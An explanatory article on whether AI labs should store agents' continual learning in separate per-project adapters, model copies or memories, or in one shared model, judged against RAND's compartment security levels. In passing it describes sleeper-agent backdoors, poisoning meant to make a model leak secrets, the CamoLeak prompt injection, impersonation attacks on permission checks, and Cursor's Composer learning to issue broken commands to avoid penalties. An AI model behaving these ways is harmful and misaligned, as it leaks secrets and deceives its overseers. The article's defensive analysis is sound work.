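# Separate adapters and model copies for each research compartment, or one shared model that keeps learning

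## What is a lab choosing between when its AI researchers learn from their work?

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to do AI research. These systems are agents, in which a language model plans a task, runs code, reads the results and tries again, sometimes for hours. A basic agent starts each job with what it learned in training and what its operators give it, and it keeps nothing when the job ends. Developers are now adding continual learning, learning that continues after deployment and lasts beyond a single session, so an agent can use what it learned from an experiment that failed days earlier.

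A lab wants its AI agents to remember their work, because an agent that repeats last month's mistakes wastes expensive computing time. But a security-minded lab also works on need-to-know: researchers see only the secrets their own project requires, so that no one person or stolen laptop can expose everything. An agent that works on every project and remembers all of it breaks that rule. The lab therefore has to choose between giving each project its own learner, which prevents projects from benefiting from one another's experience, and letting one model learn from everything, which leaves that model holding everything.

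Some of the evidence that memory helps AI agents comes from companies that sell it. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, which announces a memory feature for business customers, the Japanese online retailer Rakuten credits memory with a 97% cut in first-pass errors. This is a customer's claim about business tasks, so it is only an analogy for AI research, but a lab would understandably want the same benefit for its own agents.

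### Research secrets and compartments

The vocabulary for the security side comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve the efficiency, performance or other desirable features of AI systems. A new architecture counts, and so does a better way of cleaning training data or a trick for running a finished model cheaply. "Research secret" is a plainer name for the same thing. The definition leaves out raw datasets and the models themselves, though the RAND team adds in a footnote that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into it. (Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model does.)

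These secrets are very valuable. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A thief with enough computing power can use a stolen insight to improve every model they train from then on, whereas a stolen weight file gives them only one model. Insights can also be very small. Participants in RAND's expert workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, the basis of modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

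RAND's main remedy is to divide research information into compartments, each open only to a named set of people and systems. Compartments limit the damage from any one break-in and reduce the number of people who know everything. Leakage happens when information from a compartment reaches a person or system without clearance for it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels, each matched to a stronger attacker, from amateur hackers up to the priority operations of the most capable states. Level 1 has no compartments, and any employee who can log in can read any secret. At level 2, teams share sensitive work informally, and managers judge who needs to know. Level 3 has formal compartments, with codewords, authorisation lists, software that enforces the lists, and monitoring of whatever passes between compartments. Level 4 gives each compartment its own encryption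 keys and minimises or eliminates shared resources. Level 5 puts the most sensitive compartments in physically separate facilities, with staff who work in only one of them.

The RAND team illustrates the levels with the example of Dr. Chen, who works on data curation at a fictional company and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. At level 1 she opens the repository and reads the whole recipe. At level 2 the recipe team's lead sends her a summary. At level 3 a cleared researcher writes a sanitised summary, which reaches her through a logged channel. At level 5 the sanitised summary reaches her on removable media, which two people must handle together.

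Now suppose Dr. Chen has an AI assistant, and the model behind it spent last week learning from the recipe team's experiments. The assistant could reveal that team's secrets to her without anyone sending her anything. A model that keeps learning from every compartment can carry information between any of them in this way at any time. The RAND team lists internal coding assistants among the ways a secret can get out of its compartment, but most of its rules are about people. At level 5, for example, an employee who moves between top compartments needs a formal review and, where appropriate, a cooling-off period.

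### Four places to put what an agent learns

A fictional lab has eight compartments. Four cover data curation, the training recipe, architecture, and inference (running finished models quickly and cheaply), and the other four hold other lines of research. The agents in all eight run on the same trillion-parameter base model, the trained model that everything else starts from. After forty failed runs, an agent in the training-recipe compartment discovers that a small change to the learning schedule reduces the computing required by 5%. Where should the lab store what the agent learned?

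*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a benchmark for agents that learn on the job, has a compact way of writing down the options. An agent has weights θ and a saved state s, which covers notes, skills and anything else kept outside the model. Experience e comes in, and some update procedure U produces the next version of both:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

The lab can let θ change, or s, or both.

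The lightest option changes only the memory shard, s, which is a separate store of notes or past work that an agent reads into its context, the text the model can see while it works. For example, an agent writes a note about what it found on the learning schedule and saves it in the training-recipe shard. The next day's agents in that compartment read the note before they start. The model's weights don't change, and a person can open, correct or delete the note.

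The other options put the learning into weights. An adapter is a small set of added weights that the lab trains while the base model stays frozen. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model consists of large tables of numbers called matrices, and ordinary training can change every entry in them. LoRA leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it:

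W′ = W + BA

The lab picks the rank, which is the inner dimension that the matrices B and A share. If W is 8,192 by 8,192 and the rank is 32, then B is 8,192 by 32 and A is 32 by 8,192. Each has 262,144 weights, so the adapter adds 524,288 in total, or 0.78% of the 67.1 million in W. Doubling the rank would double that share.

The product BA is as big as W and can change every entry of it, but not independently, because every row of BA is a mixture of the same 32 rows in A. The saving comes from this restriction. The adapter is also easy to remove, since subtracting BA restores the base model. The fictional lab could train eight adapters, one per compartment, and load the right one whenever an agent starts work.

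To make a model copy, the lab duplicates the whole base model and trains the duplicate further for one compartment. Any weight in the copy can change, so the rank limit doesn't apply. One drawback is size, since eight copies of a trillion-parameter model come to eight trillion weights that the lab has to store and run.

The last option is a shared learner, one model or one pooled memory that learns from every compartment and serves them all. Once it learns the discovery about the learning schedule, every agent in the lab is a little better at training models the next day, including agents in compartments not cleared for the recipe.

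The same technology can serve more than one of these four options. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares several ways of writing new knowledge into one model. In one set-up, a single LoRA adapter keeps training across all the tasks in turn. In another, each task gets a fresh adapter, which the experimenters merge into the model before the next task begins. Both use LoRA, and both combine what is learned from every task in one model. So an adapter keeps secrets apart only if one compartment's work trained it and only that compartment can load it. The same applies to memory, since eight folders of notes that every agent can read are effectively one shared learner.

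Where the learning is stored affects how easily a lab can remove it when something goes wrong. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that once an experience has spread across a model's weights, it is hard to locate, and a single record is much harder to trace or delete than in an external store. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* says that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. With a separate adapter, the lab has the crude option of discarding the whole adapter. With a shared model, it would have to return to an earlier version and lose what the model had since learned from all eight compartments.

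A lab can also start with separate learners and consolidate them later, moving what each compartment learned into a shared learner. It can do this by training jointly on all the compartments' data. It can also use distillation, in which one model trains on the outputs of another, or merging, which combines the weights of separately trained adapters or copies by arithmetic, with no joint training on their data.

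A lab might want consolidation for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for agents that learn at two speeds. New experience goes quickly into a long-term memory outside the model, and the system periodically replays that memory and distils the useful part into the model's weights. They think memory alone is not enough, because very long contexts are slow and degrade performance, and a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its work. In the fictional lab, though, the replay step could put the secrets of eight compartments into one set of weights.

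Consolidation can also fail because of interference, which is the loss of performance on one task caused by learning, or weights, from another. Researchers described it in 1989, when they found that training a neural network on one thing after another could overwrite what it had learned first. The most severe form is called catastrophic forgetting.

### What deployed systems do in late 2026

Most general-purpose models still don't change their weights through use. Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, a December article for the legal site Lawfare, that no lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself from everyday use. On October 27, 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static".

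Claude Cowork and Codex, agent products from Anthropic and OpenAI, keep their memory outside the model. *Continual Learning Exam* describes them as running on predefined workflows for memory and skills, within which the agent can choose what to keep. The benchmark tested 17 combinations of model and agent software with the weights frozen, so that only the saved state could improve. Its 120 tasks each have five levels, and later levels build on what the agent learned in earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. It's hard to know how much of the shortfall is due to memory, because an agent can also fail a level that is simply difficult. Both companies have since released stronger models.

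Anthropic's memory feature can easily serve either design. It stores memories as files, with an audit log and the option of rolling back to an earlier version, and developers decide which agents can read or write each store. The fictional lab could set up eight closed stores or one that everybody uses. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns a single agent can't see, and puts lessons from several agents into memory. This later addition favors pooling, which is useful to a business that wants its agents to stop making the same mistake in six departments. A compartmented lab would have to decide which sessions the process may read.

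Some products do update their weights from use. One is Tab, the coding model Wilf-Townsend mentioned, which the software company Cursor was updating several times a day. Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions and turns users' reactions into reward signals. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result, and releases the new version if nothing has got noticeably worse. Each round takes about five hours. In a comparison with live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

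Those gains are modest, but the design matters more here than their size. Composer is a shared learner, meaning that many people's work trains one model, which then goes back out to users. Bad habits can spread the same way. At one stage Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding examples with broken commands and so never penalised them. Jackson and colleagues say they are also looking at versions tailored to particular organisations, which would be a step towards separate learners.

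Forgetting and abuse are two reasons more companies don't do this. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that if every piece of user feedback changed a model, bad actors could easily teach it to be racist. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a more bureaucratic reason, which I suspect people underrate.

Benchmark results, red-team reviews (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact set of weights. Once the weights change, these records describe an earlier version of the model.

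Researchers are working on the technical half of the problem. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) propose a phase in which a model moves what it has learned in context into its long-term parameters, which they say existing models can't do. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Downes (2026) describes a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion parameters adjusts its own weights. The experimenters gave the model a broken version of itself to repair, and larger models made better repairs. This is a step toward a model that can absorb a month of research, though repairing planted damage is still far from that.

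Public products are also an imperfect guide to what labs run for their own research. An internal agent has no outside customers who depend on a fixed version, and its users are staff with little reason to corrupt it, so two arguments for frozen weights are much weaker inside a lab. A lab could retrain its research agents every night on its own logs, much as Cursor does with its customers' sessions, and people outside might never know.

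## How can one shared model carry a secret from one project to another?

Suppose the fictional lab retrains a single model every night on the logs of all eight compartments. The recipe team's discovery about the learning schedule ends up somewhere in the weights. Dr. Chen, who isn't cleared to see the recipe, uses that model as her assistant.

The discovery could reach her as a passage copied from the recipe team's notes, as a paraphrased explanation, or as a number in a training script that the assistant writes for her. False material can also spread, whether it was an honest mistake or planted deliberately. Researchers have measured copying most closely, using email addresses, hospital records and invented people. These differ from training recipes, so the measurements are only analogies for what would happen inside a lab.

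### Repeating the training text

A model has memorised a string if training on the string made the model more likely to produce it. Even then, nobody may be able to extract the string, which means recovering it from the model.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often a secret has to appear in the training data before an attacker can extract it. They used LoRA adapters to fine-tune four small models of one to two billion parameters, which means they trained finished models further on a narrower set of data. Among 75,000 ordinary examples, they planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. They then simulated an attacker who knows the text just before a secret and asks the model to fill in the rest.

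With Google's Gemma 2, the attack recovered 47% of the secrets that appeared five times and 88% of those that appeared ten times. With Meta's Llama 3.2, it recovered 16% at five repetitions and 95% at twenty. With Gemma 3, it recovered almost none at up to ten repetitions, but 62% at fifty. To check that repetition itself was the cause, the team retrained Gemma 2 with the same 50 secrets at different frequencies. The attack recovered none of them at one repetition, 36% at five and 98% at fifty.

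Fifty repetitions is few for a research log, because an agent testing a learning schedule writes that schedule into the configuration file of every run and may start dozens of runs in a day.

Repetition doesn't always matter this much, though. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans, a task for which patients' names are irrelevant. The models learned names anyway, but the number of times a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the models produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the team raised the learning rate about tenfold.

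Szep and colleagues suspect that a detail's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. That would reconcile the two experiments, because Noor and colleagues trained their models to produce the secret as the answer. A learning schedule in the recipe team's logs is closer to the secret in Noor and colleagues' experiment, since the purpose of the team's work is to find a good schedule.

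Distinctive text is also at higher risk. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TRAP* that memorisation keeps growing long after a model has stopped improving on data held back for testing. Stopping training when that improvement ends prevents much of the memorisation, but helps least with rare, hard-to-predict details inside otherwise ordinary text. An unusual setting in a standard configuration file is one such detail. Small training sets and high learning rates also increased memorisation.

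The evidence on model size is mixed. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that size had no consistent effect when training stopped at the right point. In the hospital experiment, larger models could reproduce more personal details even before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning didn't consistently increase that number in models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The fictional lab's model is more than eighty times as large as any of these, so its recall could be considerably better or worse.

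The best-known defence is differential privacy, which clips each example's effect on the model during training and adds random noise, so that no single example can have much influence. Noor and colleagues recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts when they used it. But Llama's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%, where guessing would score 33%. A lab is unlikely to accept that loss in the model that does its research. Clipping without noise barely reduced accuracy, but it was an unreliable defence, and for Gemma 3 it raised extraction at fifty repetitions from 62% to 83%.

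A lab also can't easily tell which secrets are about to leak. Noor and colleagues compared three standard memorisation scores with the list of secrets that leaked. The best predictor rated 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a lab has to attack its own model to find out which secrets it leaks.

### Explaining the idea in other words

If the model has learned the principle behind the recipe team's sentences, it can explain that principle to Dr. Chen in words that appear nowhere in the logs, and a search for copied text will find nothing.

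An experiment in *TRAP*, designed for a different purpose, shows how this can happen. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues made up files on job applicants and gave each applicant a "portal number", determined by six details in the file through a rule that the text never stated. In the easiest version, where the rule was a small lookup table, the model learned the rule within a few passes over the data and could apply it to applicants it had never seen. It memorised almost nothing about individuals. When the rule was too hard to learn, the model memorised each person's number instead.

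For a hospital or an employer, the easy version is a success because the model has learned the task and forgotten the people, but for an AI lab it's a leak because the rule is the secret. Suppose a shared model had learned from thousands of runs how the best learning schedule depends on model size. It would pass a memorisation test, yet Dr. Chen could still learn everything that matters from it. The rule in the experiment was a toy, though, and real training know-how is messier.

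The same problem undermines the defence that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose. Their method splits the training data at random into two halves and trains a reference model on one of them. The main model trains on the other half and is penalised wherever it becomes much more confident than the reference model. This works well for a phone number that appears in one record, but a technique that turns up in hundreds of experiments will be in both halves, so both models will learn it and the penalty won't apply.

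The lab could instead train the reference on the other seven compartments. The penalty would then suppress anything that only the recipe logs support, but that is also what the shared model was supposed to learn from those logs.

### Advice and code that give a setting away

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call one of their attack vectors "autocomplete and code assistant leakage". An assistant that has trained on a company's whole codebase, or can search it, in effect has wider permissions than any of its users, so it may suggest sensitive code to people who can't open the files it came from. This leakage can happen by accident, or an attacker who gets into an internal model can exploit it deliberately.

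In 2025, researchers demonstrated CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat. It let attackers extract source code and access keys from other people's private repositories through prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in material that the assistant reads. Copilot Chat was looking these files up, and an operator can cut off that access. Cutting it off would not remove what a model had already learned by training on the files.

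A leak through training can also be much less obvious than a copied file. Suppose Dr. Chen asks for a script to compare two mixtures of data. The script needs a learning schedule, and the assistant fills in the one that works best. The script contains no codeword and no sentence from the recipe team's notes. Dr. Chen may not notice anything, but an intruder using her account could request a hundred scripts and look for settings that never change and differ from published practice.

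Advice can also carry a secret. If the assistant tells a researcher not to bother with a certain optimiser, it may reveal the result of an expensive failure in another compartment. In its scheme for analysing expert interviews, the RAND team counts knowing what does not work as part of an insight.

RAND's safeguards would work poorly here because they track files. At level 4, the operating system tags every file derived from a sensitive one and blocks tagged data from going where it shouldn't. Under a literal reading of this rule, weights trained on the recipe logs are a derived file and should carry the recipe's tag. A model trained on all eight compartments would carry eight tags, and hardly anyone could use it. If the lab drops the tags when it trains the model, Dr. Chen's script arrives untagged.

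A rule on training data also applies from level 2. Labs should not indiscriminately use highly sensitive insights to train models whose outputs people outside can see. Any training on these insights needs an explicit risk review, and the resulting model must stay within the same "security boundary" as the insights.

At level 2 the natural boundary is the company, so a shared internal model could pass the review. Level 3 adds formal boundaries between compartments, and each level keeps the rules of the levels below. On the most natural reading, a model trained on the recipe logs should then serve only people with clearance for the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't spell this out, and a lab that wanted a shared model could argue that the boundary is still the company. But its nightly training job would be likely to set off the lab's own security software, which from level 3 is supposed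 to raise an alert when data is repeatedly copied from several compartments into a single destination.

### False and planted material

Compartments also limit the damage from bad information. If a bug in the inference team's tests makes a useless trick look good, that team wastes a month, but a shared model that learns from those tests can spread the mistake to every team.

An attacker can do the same thing on purpose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Schuster and colleagues, who added specially written files to the training data of code-completion models. The models then suggested weak encryption in the situations the attackers had chosen. Their overall accuracy didn't drop, so ordinary testing would have missed the change. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment produced a model that put security holes into its code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard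 safety training didn't remove this behavior.

Security staff at leading AI companies told the RAND team that they worry about a version of this aimed at stealing research. Poisoned training data would produce a model that behaves normally until a certain phrase or date appears, then copies secrets to a less protected place or hides them in its output. RAND calls this a very sophisticated attack. A shared learner would make it easier, because the attacker could plant material in the logs of whichever of the eight compartments has the weakest security. The next night's training would put the trigger into the model that also works on the other seven.

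One of RAND's security measures could also cause problems with a shared model. At level 4, a lab plants "canary traps", slightly altered versions of a training recipe or a parameter setting, and watches for them outside. If a wrong number turns up at a competitor, the lab can trace it to whoever received that version. A shared model trained on these documents would learn the wrong numbers along with the right ones. It might then suggest the wrong numbers to researchers who don't know they were planted, and the lab could no longer use a leaked number to identify who leaked it.

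### Does a shared learner break the level 5 staffing rule?

The level 5 rule requires staff in the most sensitive compartments to work in only one of them, or in a closely related set. As worded, the rule covers only people, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't discuss whether it also applies to a model.

Compartments are supposed to contain a break-in, but whoever steals a shared learner's weights gets something from every compartment. Compartments are also supposed to limit how many people know everything, but a shared learner gathers all that information in a machine. In some ways this is worse than having one employee who knows too much, because the model can answer the whole company at once and an employee can answer only a few colleagues at a time. A cooling-off period wouldn't help much either. It works for employees because what they know about a project goes out of date, but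 a model that trains every night stays current on all eight projects.

A defender of the shared model could point out that the lab can record every word the model produces, which no employee would tolerate, and that nobody can bribe or blackmail it. The RAND team also admits that the staffing rule is especially hard on AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from different areas. A single closely guarded model that combined those ideas might expose fewer secrets than a group of senior researchers with broad clearances.

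That is a reasonable case for one model that a handful of people can use, but not for one that serves everybody. The conflict also already arises at level 4, which minimises or eliminates shared resources, because a model that trains on every compartment and answers questions from all of them is plainly a shared resource. At level 5 no network connects the top compartments, so two people would have to carry the nightly update on removable media.

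### Models that check the user's clearance

The best defence of a shared model is that it doesn't have to reveal everything it has learned to every user. Several groups have built models that give different answers to users with different permissions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, do it with a password. The key is a string of ten random tokens, which an authorised user puts in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the conversation. The training examples each pair a question with two possible answers, one detailed and one a refusal. For a question about protected knowledge, the detailed answer is the preferred one if the key is present, and the refusal is preferred if it isn't. Training then minimises this loss:

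loss = −log σ( β [ log f(y₁ | k, x) / f₀(y₁ | k, x) − log f(y₂ | k, x) / f₀(y₂ | k, x) ] )

Here x is the question, k the key, y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one. The model being trained assigns the probabilities f, and a frozen copy made before this training began assigns f₀. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference in brackets counts. The loss falls as the model favours y₁ over y₂ more strongly than the frozen copy does. Without the key, k drops out and y₁ and y₂ swap places. The knowledge stays in the weights throughout, and the model learns when to use it.

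Liu and colleagues first tried this on medical questions as a whole. Their Llama 3 version answered nearly all the questions it should have and refused nearly all the others. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 65.2 to 63.9.

Their other test is closer to a lab's problem. They trained models on invented biographies of 200 authors and then protected 20 of the authors. The Llama 3 version scored 97 out of 100 overall, but most of the questions were about unprotected authors. The published precision and recall imply that it answered about 43 of the 400 protected questions that arrived without the key, or 11%. One Llama 2 version answered about 69, and a larger one about 5. Some of those answers may have been wrong, so the disclosure rate could be lower. Still, particular facts, such as research secrets, seem harder to protect than a whole subject like medicine.

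SudoLM's attack tests were limited. The models refused every time the team tried a random wrong key, but nobody tried to persuade them to answer without the right one. SudoLM also has a single fixed key and two levels of access, but the fictional lab would need eight levels. The shared model would learn new secrets every night, so each night someone would have to label them and train the model's refusals.

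Other designs leave the weights unchanged and adjust the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, found that activations shift in consistent directions when the prompt states a different permission level. Their system learns a small set of these directions and pushes the activations along them to match the user's level. They tested it on medical records with four kinds of user and four permission levels for each. With no controls, the models disclosed restricted details in about 97% of cases. Putting the rules in the prompt cut this to 9% for Llama 3.1 and 42% for Qwen 2.5. PERMIT cut it to 0% and 2.5%, respectively. When users pretended to be administrators, Llama with PERMIT leaked restricted details in 1% of cases.

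These results are good, but the test put each record in the model's context, whereas a shared learner would have the secrets trained into its weights. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and describe PERMIT as a supplement to ordinary access control.

In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a similar method that needs no training. They record the average activations for each permission and steer a user's query towards the average for that user's permission and away from the others. The model refuses a query that lands too far away. In tests on a made-up company with five departments, prompts impersonating someone from another department succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, down from about 90% with no controls.

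That may be good enough against an accident-prone colleague, but a spy can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, twenty attempts would succeed at least once 85% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but counting repeated attempts is the right way to assess the risk from an intruder with a stolen login.

Zhang and colleagues also measure violations in ordinary use by counting restricted terms in the output. This count would miss the leak in Dr. Chen's script, which contains a secret schedule but no restricted terms.

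A thief who takes the weights can bypass the clearance check by training the model further. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface to weaken the training that kept it from reproducing memorized text. They then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that had remained in the model since OpenAI used them in earlier training.

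At RAND's level 4, by contrast, the separate encryption keys prevent an intruder who fully controls one compartment's servers from learning anything about the others. A permission-aware model can't provide that protection. It could reasonably be added at level 2, where the need-to-know rule is informal anyway and the aim is to stop opportunistic attackers who make only a moderate effort.

### Removing a secret afterwards

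If the recipe does get into the wrong model, the lab might try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove something specific from a model. Early methods trained the model to do badly on the unwanted text, which tended to be unstable and to damage its other abilities. Szep and colleagues tested a gentler method called UnDial, which takes the model's own predictions, lowers the scores of the words to be forgotten, and trains the model to match the altered version.

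UnDial and another method applied after fine-tuning generally balanced privacy and performance more steadily than differential privacy did on the hospital records and a set of synthetic financial documents. They did especially well when the attacker could sample 32 completions for each prompt. Differential privacy did better on some measures, and it cut one kind of leakage on the discharge summaries by more than 60%, the most of any method. How well unlearning worked also depended heavily on the quality and size of the list of things to forget.

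This is moderately encouraging for hospitals but less informative for a lab. The team ran UnDial on one set of names and then tested whether different names came out. The models had become less likely to produce names in general. A lab would need to know whether one particular learning schedule was gone, including every paraphrase of it and every script that uses it. The study's attackers could only send queries, so the results also don't cover someone who has the weights and can train them further.

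A model that keeps learning gets further training every night anyway. This training isn't designed to bring back old material, as the training in the ChatGPT experiment was, but months of updates might still bring back a secret that unlearning had suppressed. The lab would also have to remove the recipe team's logs from the nightly training data, or the model would learn the schedule again.

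## How well do separate adapters, copies and memories keep projects apart?

The fictional lab could avoid this clean-up by never training Dr. Chen's model on the recipe team's logs. The model then couldn't reveal what's in them, however cleverly she or an intruder worded the question. Training a model on the logs and having it check clearances doesn't guarantee this, because the secret is still in its weights.

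The guarantee covers only what was learned from the data, and a model can sometimes learn the same things without it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained small models on children's stories and withheld certain topics. A model that had seen no stories in the "deadline" category still predicted them as well as a model trained on all the stories did 65% of the way through its training. It had learned most of what it needed from other stories. A capable model might likewise work out the recipe team's learning schedule from published papers, and storing the recipe somewhere else wouldn't prevent that.

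### AdapterSwap, step by step

Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, built an early system of this kind at Johns Hopkins University. It works in five steps:

1. Split the data by who may see it, and split large categories again if training on them would take too long.
2. Train one LoRA adapter on each part, with the base model frozen.
3. Fit a retriever, a small program that predicts which adapter suits a given question.
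4. When a question arrives, rank the adapters and remove those the user has no right to.
5. Apply the best remaining adapter to the base model and generate the answer.

To fit the retriever, a separate language model turns sample documents from each part into lists of 768 numbers, and a statistical method compresses these lists while keeping the parts as distinct as possible. The retriever then learns one cluster per adapter. A new question is converted the same way, and the retriever selects the adapters whose clusters are nearest to it.

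The team gives the example of a hospital where a cardiologist and someone in the finance office both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on patient records, while the finance office's draws on payroll and supply spending.

To test the system, Fleshman and colleagues took about a million web pages from 21 websites and treated each website as a separate access category. They gave four models of about seven billion parameters the first half of a page and measured how well they predicted the second half. The measure is perplexity:

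perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens) )

T is the number of tokens in the second half. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 28 means its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 28 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Best adapter, with access | Best adapter, without access | Average of best two | Average of best three |
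|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 | 1,456 |
| Llama 2 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 | 43.0 |

Mistral's perplexity rose from 1.9 to 28.2 when it lost access to the right adapter. The system applied the next-best adapter instead, which had been trained on a different website, and this substitution probably caused some of the rise.

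A deletion test gives a better idea of how much individual documents matter. The team removed some documents from an adapter's training data and retrained only that adapter on the rest of the website. Mistral's perplexity on the deleted documents rose from 1.4 to 15.4. Retraining one adapter took as little as an eightieth of the computing needed to fine-tune on the whole dataset.

Retraining an adapter without the deleted text is much more reliable than unlearning, because the new adapter was never trained on that text. If the recipe team had to purge an experiment, the lab would retrain the recipe adapter and leave the other seven alone. But it would first have to find every copy of the secret, and a learning schedule may appear in hundreds of configuration files.

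The last two columns of the table show poor results for users with more than one clearance. Three of the four models did worse when the two best adapters were averaged than when the user was denied the right adapter. Fleshman and colleagues call these results reasonable for every model except Gemma, which seems too favourable. The adapters interfere with each other. Poor selection doesn't explain the results, because the right adapter was among the best two 82% to 88% of the time. The test favoured single adapters, since each page belonged to only one website, and the team cites earlier work in which mixtures did better on unfamiliar subjects.

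These results are from 2024, and they tested models that are very small by today's standards on completing web pages, not on research. But the separation doesn't depend on the model's size, because an adapter that never trained on the recipe logs contains nothing from them.

### How can a lab check the separation?

A theoretical guarantee of separation gives little protection if the server loads the wrong adapter. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) defines correct access control and provides two ways to test for it.

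A security domain is a body of records that all require the same credentials, roughly what a lab would call a compartment. A system enforces access correctly if it computes every answer using only weights trained on domains the user is allowed to see, plus any weights that belong to no particular domain. That exception covers an untouched base model but not one retrained on all eight compartments' logs.

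For the tests, an auditor poses as different users, sends the same questions, and compares what comes back. One score, the Utility Gap Index, measures how much worse the answers get when the system switches to another domain's adapter:

UGI = average of | U(q, own adapter) − U(q, other adapter) |

Here q is a question from the first domain, and U measures answer quality from 0 to 1, for example by the share of answers that match word for word.

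The other score is the Domain Distinguishability Index, or DDI. The auditor turns on one domain's adapter, feeds the model a mixture of records from that adapter's training data and from another domain's, and tries to tell them apart by how confidently the model predicts each one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high score is good here because it means the adapters hold different things, though in ordinary privacy research it would be a failure because it means the model exposes which records it was trained on.

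Jayaraman and colleagues tested two models of seven and eight billion parameters on five datasets. When each user had one domain, DDI was between 0.93 and 1.00 on four of the datasets. The utility gap was smaller, about 0.5 at best. The fifth dataset consisted of medical questions that a clustering algorithm had divided into ten fairly similar groups. On this dataset the utility gap almost disappeared, but DDI remained between 0.77 and 1.00, depending on the model and the attack method.

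Research compartments may well resemble those medical questions. The architecture team's adapter could answer a training question nearly as well as the recipe team's own adapter, because the two subjects overlap. A small utility gap therefore doesn't prove a leak, and Jayaraman and colleagues recommend DDI for audits.

Both scores are averages over many records, so they would hardly change if Dr. Chen's adapter had picked up a single learning schedule from a misfiled log, which is the kind of leak a lab fears most. They are good for detecting a server that ignores permissions. To detect a single leaked secret, the lab would have to plant fake settings in one compartment and try to extract them through the others.

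For users with several clearances, the team compared switching on all the relevant adapters together, merging them beforehand, and training a new adapter on the combined data. With two domains of factual questions and Llama 3.1, the utility gap for word-for-word answers was 0.20 with both adapters switched on, 0.18 after merging and 0.59 with a new adapter.

Training an adapter on the combined data clearly works best, but eight compartments allow 247 combinations of two or more. A lab would only need adapters for the combinations its staff are cleared for. Each adapter would also be a small shared learner containing secrets from several compartments, so only people cleared for all of them should be able to load it.

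### Choosing an adapter without pooling the secrets

AdapterSwap's retriever has its own weakness because someone must fit it on samples from every compartment. Two of the system's developers, Fleshman and Van Durme (2025), later wrote in *SEQR* that where security is strict, training a router on data from several protected compartments "is not an option", because attackers can extract information about training data from a trained model.

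Their alternative picks the adapter that makes the largest correction, because an adapter tends to make a larger correction when the input resembles its own training data. If x is the vector of numbers entering a layer of the model, adapter i's correction is the vector BᵢAx, and the size of the correction is that vector's length, ‖BᵢAx‖.

Calculating every correction in full would be slow when there are many adapters, so SEQR takes a short cut. All the adapters share the same matrix A, which is random and stays frozen, so no compartment's data has shaped it. Only the B matrices learn. The system then factors each one:

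Bᵢ = QᵢRᵢ, which gives ‖BᵢAx‖ = ‖RᵢAx‖

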